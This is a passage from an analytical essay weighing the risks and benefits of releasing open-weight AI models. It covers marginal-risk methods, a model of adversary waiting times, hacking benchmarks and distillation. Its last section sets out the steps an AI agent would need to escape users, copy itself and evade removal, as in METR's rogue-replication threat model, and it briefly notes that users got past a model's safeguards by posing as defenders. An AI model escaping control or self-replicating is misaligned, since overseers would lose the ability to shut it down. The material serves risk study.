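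The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a way to avoid waiting indefinitely. American laboratories would commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get legal protection to cooperate on security. A schedule would pressure evaluators to reach a decision, but it couldn't improve their tests. If Krueger is right, passing those tests would mean only that nobody had found a danger yet.

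Tests that can detect danger but can't prove safety are enough to justify withholding a model. A developer could withhold any model that gave attackers substantial help after determined retraining, regardless of its ranking, and publish the others without claiming to have proved them safe. This policy would miss some dangerous models, particularly those with large overhangs, but it would block some that Millidge's frontier condition would allow. It also wouldn't require anyone to certify that society was ready.

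## The case for judging release by whom withholding delays

The threshold argument depends on what an attacker could do with an open model. Another approach compares this with what the attacker would do if the developer kept the weights private. Suppose a criminal group would find an equally good model elsewhere three months later. Withholding the weights would delay that group by three months, but it would also delay or shut out everyone who would have used the model for something good.

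### Risk beyond what already exists

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for this comparison. It limits marginal risk to deliberate misuse and measures it against either closed models or older technologies such as web search. An analyst first identifies a threat and the people behind it, then works out how much of the harm already happens and how society defends against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, assesses how easily new defences could cope, and states the remaining assumptions.

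Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but people could already find such information online. The incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

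Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model. They rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with no editing skill produce such images. Many of these models also run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can take them out of circulation.

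The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not give attackers the advantage. It applied to the models of early 2024, which were far worse at hacking than those of 2026, so someone would have to repeat the analysis to know whether the rating still holds.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI similarly compared it with closed models and with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI gave more weight to the harm gpt-oss would add than it had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model after publishing it. But Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines systematically.

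Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't account for the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding. They also leave out AI takeover, the risk that worries Millidge most.

### A model of waiting times

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) tries to account for the harm withholding can do. In the paper's mathematical model, a laboratory that already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence has four options. It can keep the weights and control who uses the system. It can give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. It can publish them immediately with safeguards on by default, or publish them with almost no restrictions.

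Three groups might use the system. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the weights. *Opportunists* lack the means to do this and mostly act when a public release makes misuse easy. *Defenders* are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect computer systems.

A substitute is any other model good enough for the job. A group might build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, wait for a foreign company to publish one, or train one on the answers of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Commey combines these routes into a single rate, λ (lambda), for each group. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years, and the chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long the group has been looking.

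After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). If it has one, the published weights add nothing. If it doesn't, they add q, the usefulness of the model to that group. On average, then, release adds

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at time t. The table works this out at one year, using Commey's baseline rates and assuming that the model is equally useful to everyone.

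| Group | λ | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunists | about 0 | no substitute in sight | about 0% | nearly q |

If the laboratory withheld the weights, defenders would wait longer for a substitute than the states and sophisticated criminal groups it was trying to stop. Defenders therefore gain more from release than these adversaries do.

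The size of this effect depends on the time since release. After three months, sophisticated adversaries gain 0.79q and defenders gain 0.84q, which is nearly the same. After two years, the gains are 0.15q and 0.25q. Defenders then gain about two-thirds more than the adversaries, but both gains are small because most of each group would have had a substitute by then.

Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The assumption that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders is plausible if the attacker is a state agency and the defender is a small hospital, but less plausible if the attacker is a criminal gang and the defender is a large bank.

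### Why faster attackers don't settle the matter

In the table, release helps opportunists most. Suppose a unit of capability does equal harm in the hands of either group of attackers. Release then adds about 1.39 units for attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so each unit would have to do about 2.8 times as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in attackers' hands to break even. Opportunists may well do less harm with a model than a state would, but they would have to do much less before the comparison favoured release. Commey also adds a one-off penalty for losses that result from being unable to recall the weights.

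A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's baseline assumes that it is slightly more useful to sophisticated adversaries, which narrows the gap at one year to about 0.43 against 0.47. In a more extreme example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to the adversaries because the model is five times as useful to them. Defenders also have more to do before a model's abilities protect anyone, because they have to test each patch and get people to install it.

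To compare the four options, Commey combines estimates of these harms, the wider benefits of access and the drawback of irreversibility. In a simplified version, publishing becomes better than controlled access once sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes fast enough. But if opportunists would do enough damage, controlled access stays better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

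With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders access first and publish the weights with safeguards 1.72 years later. Publishing with safeguards immediately is nearly as good. Commey warns against treating the length of the delay as a recommendation, partly because it is near the calculation's two-year limit.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and almost unrestricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with immediate release with safeguards at 33.4%.

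In these results, the damage from opportunistic misuse matters more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access won 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse did the least damage and 38.2% when it did the most. It won 25.3% when sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest. Anyone using this argument for release therefore needs to know how much damage amateurs would do, as well as whether states would get the technology anyway.

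Safeguarded release's strong results also depend on the baseline's questionable assumption that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. Commey accepts that sophisticated adversaries will remove the safeguards, and opportunists could download a copy that someone else had already stripped. If most did, safeguarded release would work much like unrestricted release, which won least often.

### Hugging Face and the locked-out defender

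In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the defender needed an open model. The company's security team wanted to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading closed models, but the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this was because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

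The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face didn't name the closed models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The problem was therefore a little different from the one described in Cybernews, because Hugging Face had access to capable closed models but couldn't use them for this task.

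The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a broader case to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He said attackers already use agents without guardrails, and defenders need the same capabilities. Open models, he said, "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". He runs a business built on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, where it wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

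The episode is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a defender responding to an attack, but weaker evidence of how much GLM-5.2 helped. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also used language models, had already detected the intrusion, and the company credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack, not with stopping it. Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison or knows how often closed models refuse legitimate work of this kind.

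Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which many defenders lack. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but not run it. The formula counts a model as a benefit to defenders as soon as someone publishes it, so it may overstate how much release helps the organisations that are easiest to attack.

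A closed developer could meet some of this need without publishing anything. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the breach and encouraged other defenders to apply. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has confirmed, with detailed logs and a review afterwards. Another suggestion is to let important organisations keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines. Both would help defenders without giving opportunists the same access, but organisations would have to arrange them before an attack. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 immediately because Z.AI had already published it.

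Hackers also had access to GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), users of hacking forums were finding ways around the model's limits within weeks of its release. Some got past them by telling the model that they wanted to protect their company, and no provider could ban anyone who ran it on their own computer. The release therefore helped both a defender and would-be attackers, and neither report gives any way to tell which effect was larger.

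### The letter from industry

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic, which warned about GLM-5.3 two months later, is not on the list.

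In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds. Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories say that open weights create competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply.

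On safety, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and study attacks. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders, and Commey's model shows when that point would matter. But the signatories don't compare the gains to defenders with the gains to opportunists, and the model suggests that the decision depends largely on this comparison. They also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for harms that start small and grow slowly. This approach works badly for a sudden, severe harm, because nobody can recall the weights after it has occurred.

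The signatories also do not name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their own strongest models closed, so a company can support the letter without believing that every model should be open. Many of the other signatories sell chips, computing services or products that depend on open models. The number of signatories shows how widely the industry opposes a ban, but adds little evidence about safety.

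### If the open model is in the lead

Defenders of open release often say that attackers would get the capability anyway, which is more convincing when stronger closed models exist, since an attacker might steal one, distil it or get around its safeguards. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from Commey's model, not a result in the paper. If an open model were the first to reach some dangerous ability, no substitute would exist. An attacker could only steal the weights before publication, build an equivalent or wait for someone else to catch up. Waiting times would lengthen, so λ would fall.

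In one example, Commey sets λ for sophisticated adversaries at 0.2, which means they wait an average of five years for a substitute. Release then adds 0.82q to what they can do after one year, about twice the 0.39q in the baseline. Defenders would have no substitute either. If their rate also fell to 0.2, they would gain the same 0.82q and lose their advantage over the adversaries. Anyone who still wanted to publish would have to show that defenders would make better use of the model, because withholding it would delay attackers as much as defenders.

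Five years is probably too long. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open models trail comparable closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If closed developers could catch up with an open leader as quickly, nobody would have a substitute for perhaps six months, and then many people might get one at about the same time. A constant rate doesn't fit this pattern. Publication would add the full q to every group during those six months and much less afterwards, so the decision would depend on how much harm attackers could do in that time that defenders could not repair later.

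A head start for defenders is also more useful when adversaries must wait longer for a substitute. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders take about five months on average to turn access into working protection. With a one-year head start, they have about a 70% chance of finishing before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. If λ for the adversaries falls to 0.2, the chance rises to about 86%. But the calculation leaves out leaks, and one careless recipient could leak the only model of its kind. A head start would therefore be safer if the developer let defenders use the model on its own servers instead of sending them the weights.

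This gives some support to Millidge's frontier condition, although being first matters here only because it makes substitutes harder to find. Being first also matters little if the ability doesn't help attackers, and Kimi K3's lead in writing website code probably doesn't.

Waiting times are less helpful for judging Millidge's other condition, self-propagating agents. Commey's three groups are all people who use a model for their own purposes, so an agent that spreads without anyone directing it belongs to none of them. Its harm could enter the calculation only through the one-off penalty for irreversibility, which whoever does the calculation would have to guess in advance.

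## Whether open models have reached or moved the frontier

Millidge's frontier condition and the argument from waiting times both depend on whether an open model was the first to reach some ability. People who say that open models are "pushing the frontier" often leave this unclear, because the phrase can mean four different things. Each meaning requires different evidence and matters to a different part of the dispute.

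| Meaning | What would show it | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| *Overall lead*: an open model beats every closed model | Higher scores than any closed model across many kinds of task, including on tests the developer has never seen | Millidge's frontier condition |
| *Domain lead*: an open model beats every closed model in one field | Independent tests in that field, with the closed models' filters switched off | Commey's waiting times, if the ability is dangerous |
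| *Shared methods*: closed laboratories adopt techniques that open developers published | A closed laboratory's own account of how it built a model | Whether openness speeds up the leading laboratories |
| *Open frontier*: an open model beats earlier open models but trails closed ones | Comparison with the best model that people could already download | A danger threshold below the frontier |

### The overall lag

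From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models lagged the world's leading models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. This was slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by taking the highest-scoring open model then available and counting back to the last date when the world's leading model was not significantly better.

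How far open models trail the frontier depends a lot on what counts as "significantly better". Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch resampled them many times and recalculated the index each time. It treated an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under Epoch's rule, it could still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro if it scored higher in 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

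Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the estimate of four months looks generous to open models.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

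The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The newest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. These figures are for single models, while Epoch's average includes days when the best open model had already been out for some time, so the 93 days does not show that the gap has narrowed by a month since May.

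Comparisons across several years are even less reliable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring every past model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. A test that was hard for the models of 2024 may be so easy for all the models of 2026 that it shows no gap between open and closed ones.

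Most of these estimates put open models three to six months behind closed ones, and none puts an open model ahead. Moonshot itself wrote, in a passage Clark quotes in *Import AI 465*, that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

The lag is longer, perhaps by several months, for models that people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

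### Leads in single fields

Open developers have a better claim to lead in particular fields, though much of the evidence comes from their own reports. Zhang cites Moonshot's report that Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. Zhang also cites DeepSeek's report that a special version of its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, beat GPT-5 and matched Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning tests. The DeepSeek result is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-5 was nearly four months old by then and the model only matched Gemini 3 Pro. The standard version of V3.2 also scored 7 points below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's broader index.

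Kimi K3's results vary even more with the choice of test. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that K3 often came first on benchmarks for agents that work for long periods. But K3 came only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical agent work, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first. Clark sees signs that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks in a way that made it perform somewhat worse elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but RedMonk's mixed results are consistent with his suspicion.

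RedMonk thinks raw rankings matter less than whether a model is good enough for real work. It uses the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one marker of that level, and thinks open models reached it in April 2026, or by July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models had to interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

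Biology is the most likely exception to this pattern, because many of the strongest specialised models come from universities and non-profit institutes that publish their work. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, for example, processes DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and the institute released its weights, code and training data in 2025. In a field like this, the best open models may be the best models that exist, and the lag between open and closed chatbots doesn't show whether they are behind. This is hard to confirm, because a company could have a better model that it has never described.

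In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied two ways of limiting the danger from such models. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but fine-tuning could sometimes reverse the effect. It also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, keeping a tool's weights private offers little protection once its developers have described how it works.

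### Hacking

The most detailed measurements of a dangerous ability are of hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those for people with technical backgrounds but little security knowledge to those for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.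 DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a break-in at a company. An agent starts inside a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not one of the best hacking models even then. V4-Pro's lag on this task was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range.

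AISI treats the long-task results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has trouble sustaining a long plan. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then got stuck, which either problem could explain. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

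The models differed more in price than in ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts could help a great deal with tasks that V4-Pro completes occasionally, but they would not help if it failed at the same step every time.

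AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides "The Last Ones", they used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The score measures how far the model progresses, from triggering a flaw to the most serious outcome, letting an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The table also includes the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and a later score for GLM-5.3 from news.baeke.info (2026), which appears to be Z.AI's own figure.

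| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws that led to running any code (of 41) | Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 (open, August 2026) | 54.4% | – | – |
| Leading US models (closed), average | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |

In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 clearly beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the closed models, which the institutes tested with their outer safeguards switched off. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms,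 so a real attack would be harder. The institutes call the assessment preliminary, partly because they could run only a few of their tests on K3.

Of the open models, GLM-5.3 has the strongest claim to lead the frontier in hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it trailed closed models on tests of turning flaws into attacks. It was more than 20 points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, and it solved 105 tasks in two hours on ExploitGym, compared with 181 for Mythos 5.

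In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, was at about the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of the range AISI gave in July. The two groups use different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened, but there is no sign that it kept narrowing. AISI had warned that its result might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April that open models had not yet matched.

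A model half a year behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

### Methods that closed laboratories adopt

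Open developers can also move the frontier without leading it, by publishing a technique that a closed laboratory then uses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says closed developers often use such techniques. Individual cases are hard to trace because companies reveal little about how they build their best models.

gpt-oss provides one documented example. In the technical description that OpenAI published with it, the company names YaRN, a technique that lets a model handle much longer texts than it originally trained on. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues introduced the technique in *YaRN* (2023) after developing it on Meta's open Llama models. OpenAI's description covers only its open models, so it doesn't reveal whether GPT-5 uses YaRN as well, but it shows that a leading closed laboratory took up a method from the open community.

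DeepSeek R1 is a more famous but less clear case. Epoch AI describes it as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had developed this kind of reasoning model first, so R1 did not advance the frontier of ability. But DeepSeek published how it had trained R1, which OpenAI had not done for o1. Some other closed developers probably learned from this, though this is a guess.

YaRN is an example of the capabilities research that Millidge left out of his thought experiment. If closed laboratories routinely adopt such research, open models have sped up the companies that he thinks pose almost all the existential risk, even while trailing those companies' models. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. A ban on publishing weights would prevent only part of it, because a developer can describe a method in a paper and keep the model private.

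### Does distillation keep open models behind?

If open developers depend on distillation (training on a stronger model's answers), they might approach the frontier quickly but struggle to pass it, because they would be copying abilities a closed model already has. Millidge's frontier condition would then take longer to meet than a lag of a few months suggests.

Two unconfirmed accusations support this view. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.AI did not respond when Axios asked for comment. A few weeks later Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. He also claimed that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If true, that would help explain K3's progress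 even without distillation.

The Decoder argues that K3's test results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming and general knowledge but little about attacks. K3 fits this pattern, with strong general scores and weak scores on ExploitBench. But the pattern has other possible causes. For example, Moonshot may not have trained K3 for hacking.

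The same reasoning doesn't fit GLM-5.2 well. If Z.AI had copied it from filtered models, it should also be relatively weak at hacking, but CAISI found that it was closer to the frontier on hacking (about four months behind) than overall (about six months behind). Z.AI could have found ways around the filters, but then filtering would not be a reliable way to keep open models behind.

GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with the claim that open models can only follow. According to Axios, Z.AI trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A computer can check automatically whether an attack worked, so a model can learn from this kind of practice without relying on a rival model's answers or being limited by their quality. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2 had two months earlier, although Z.AI may have made other changes too.

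Distillation may therefore explain why open developers catch up so quickly on ordinary tasks, but it gives us little reason to expect them to stay behind, especially in fields like hacking, where a model can check its own work. Money and computing power may limit them more, since practice on this scale takes a great deal of both.

### OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss

Most of the comparisons above test a model roughly as its developer supplies it, so they may understate what someone could do by retraining the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace and colleagues tried to measure this before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a capable attacker might.

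The researchers studied two dangers, biological weapons and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and is rewarded for doing well. The model could browse the web during these tasks. For hacking, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

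They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed o3 model and a group of existing open models. At that time, o3 was below the level of biological and hacking ability that OpenAI classed as "High". The comparison with o3 shows whether a release would move the closed frontier, and the comparison with the open models shows whether it would move the open one.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that, compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. They say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

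The margins were sometimes small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, so open models had almost reached the closed frontier on that test before gpt-oss came out. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering written questions is far from making a weapon in a laboratory, so these scores don't show that any of these models could take a novice through the whole process.

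A model can advance the open frontier in one dangerous field without advancing it in general ability, so a developer who looks only at overall rankings could miss it. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141, five points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. It therefore did not advance the open frontier in general ability, but it may have done so slightly in biology.

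The comparison with o3 is reassuring only because OpenAI did not consider o3 highly dangerous. A developer repeating the test against a more dangerous closed model would also need to compare the new model with a fixed level of danger. The older open models used as baselines need the same retraining as the new model, or the new model may seem to add abilities that an attacker could already have gotten by retraining an older one.

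The test can't establish the true worst case either. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its result is a high estimate for August 2025, but overhangs could still make it too low. OpenAI was also testing its own product while deciding whether to release it. The results apply to gpt-oss and aren't evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026.

AISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cover newer models, but AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. The results are better read as a minimum estimate of the models' capabilities, while OpenAI's method aims to estimate the maximum. For models near the open frontier, the difference between these estimates could matter as much as the lag itself.

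### A verdict on each meaning

*Overall lead.* Open models had not met Millidge's frontier condition by early December 2026. They have trailed the frontier by a few months for most of the past three years, and the gap has not shrunk steadily. But that gap is much smaller than the "significant margin" his argument assumed, and one unusually strong release could close it. Some developers have become less open as their models improved. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to K2, according to @IT. This fits the prediction in *Open Weight Durability* that laboratories will publish less as they catch up. However, licence terms would not stop a criminal from using a model that is already public.

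Open models have led in some fields, such as writing website code, and probably lead in parts of biology. In hacking, GLM-5.3 beat a leading closed model on a test of finding known flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Biology deserves more attention in this debate because an open model that leads there could be the first to offer a dangerous ability, and we couldn't foresee this from how far general-purpose open models lag behind closed ones.

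Closed laboratories adopt methods that open developers publish. There is good evidence of this, but almost none on how much faster it makes them. Someone who fears the leading laboratories most should probably worry more about published methods helping those laboratories than about an open model overtaking them.

Open developers have repeatedly raised the open frontier, the capability of the best open models. In hacking alone, they set three new highs for open models within about two months in the summer of 2026, with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each release gave a more capable model to attackers who can't get past the safeguards on closed models.

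## Whether agents built on open weights can copy themselves and keep running

In most tests of hacking ability, someone gives the model a target and decides what to do with the result. Millidge's other condition concerns agents that nobody directs any more, because they have escaped their users and survive on the internet. An agent would have to do five things to fit that description:

- *Leave the user's control*, by running somewhere the user can't switch it off.
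- *Obtain machines or money*, either by taking over other people's computers or by earning enough to rent some.
- *Install a working copy*, which means moving its weights and harness to the new machine and starting them.
- *Repeat the process*, so that each copy can make more copies without help.
- *Survive removal*, as owners, hosting companies and security teams find copies and delete them.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, was early to consider whether agents could earn money and use it to get more computing power. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) looked for agents that could do this, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. METR did not require an agent to steal its own weights, so that the test would still be useful if the weights had already leaked. The test therefore also suits open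 models, whose weights are public.

In 2024 METR published its "rogue replication" threat model, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises as concerning autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, such an agent must be able to make money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies, and adapt to new circumstances or security measures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a population of agents that keeps running after its original task ends, with no one able to shut down every copy.

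An agent with money is harder to shut down, because it can rent new machines to replace the ones it loses. Renting requires no hacking, but the hosting company can close the account. The agent could instead hack into other people's machines and use them for free, though the owners may notice and wipe them. The larger experiments so far have all studied this kind of theft.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

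*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) tests the necessary skills one at a time, in four groups: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on a new machine and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families.

An agent can meet this standard while succeeding on only 7% of attempts, because if attempts are independent, it will still succeed at least once in ten tries more often than not. Replication also requires using the skills in sequence, and four steps that each work half the time will all work only about 6% of the time. RepliBench showed that most of the required skills existed by 2025, but not that any agent could combine them.

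Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the copying steps together in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put 32 models, nearly all with open weights, into the same simple harness and told each to copy itself to another machine. They chose open models because a copied agent that relies on a closed model stops working once the developer cuts off access. An attempt succeeded only if both the model and its harness were running on the target machine and responded to a greeting.

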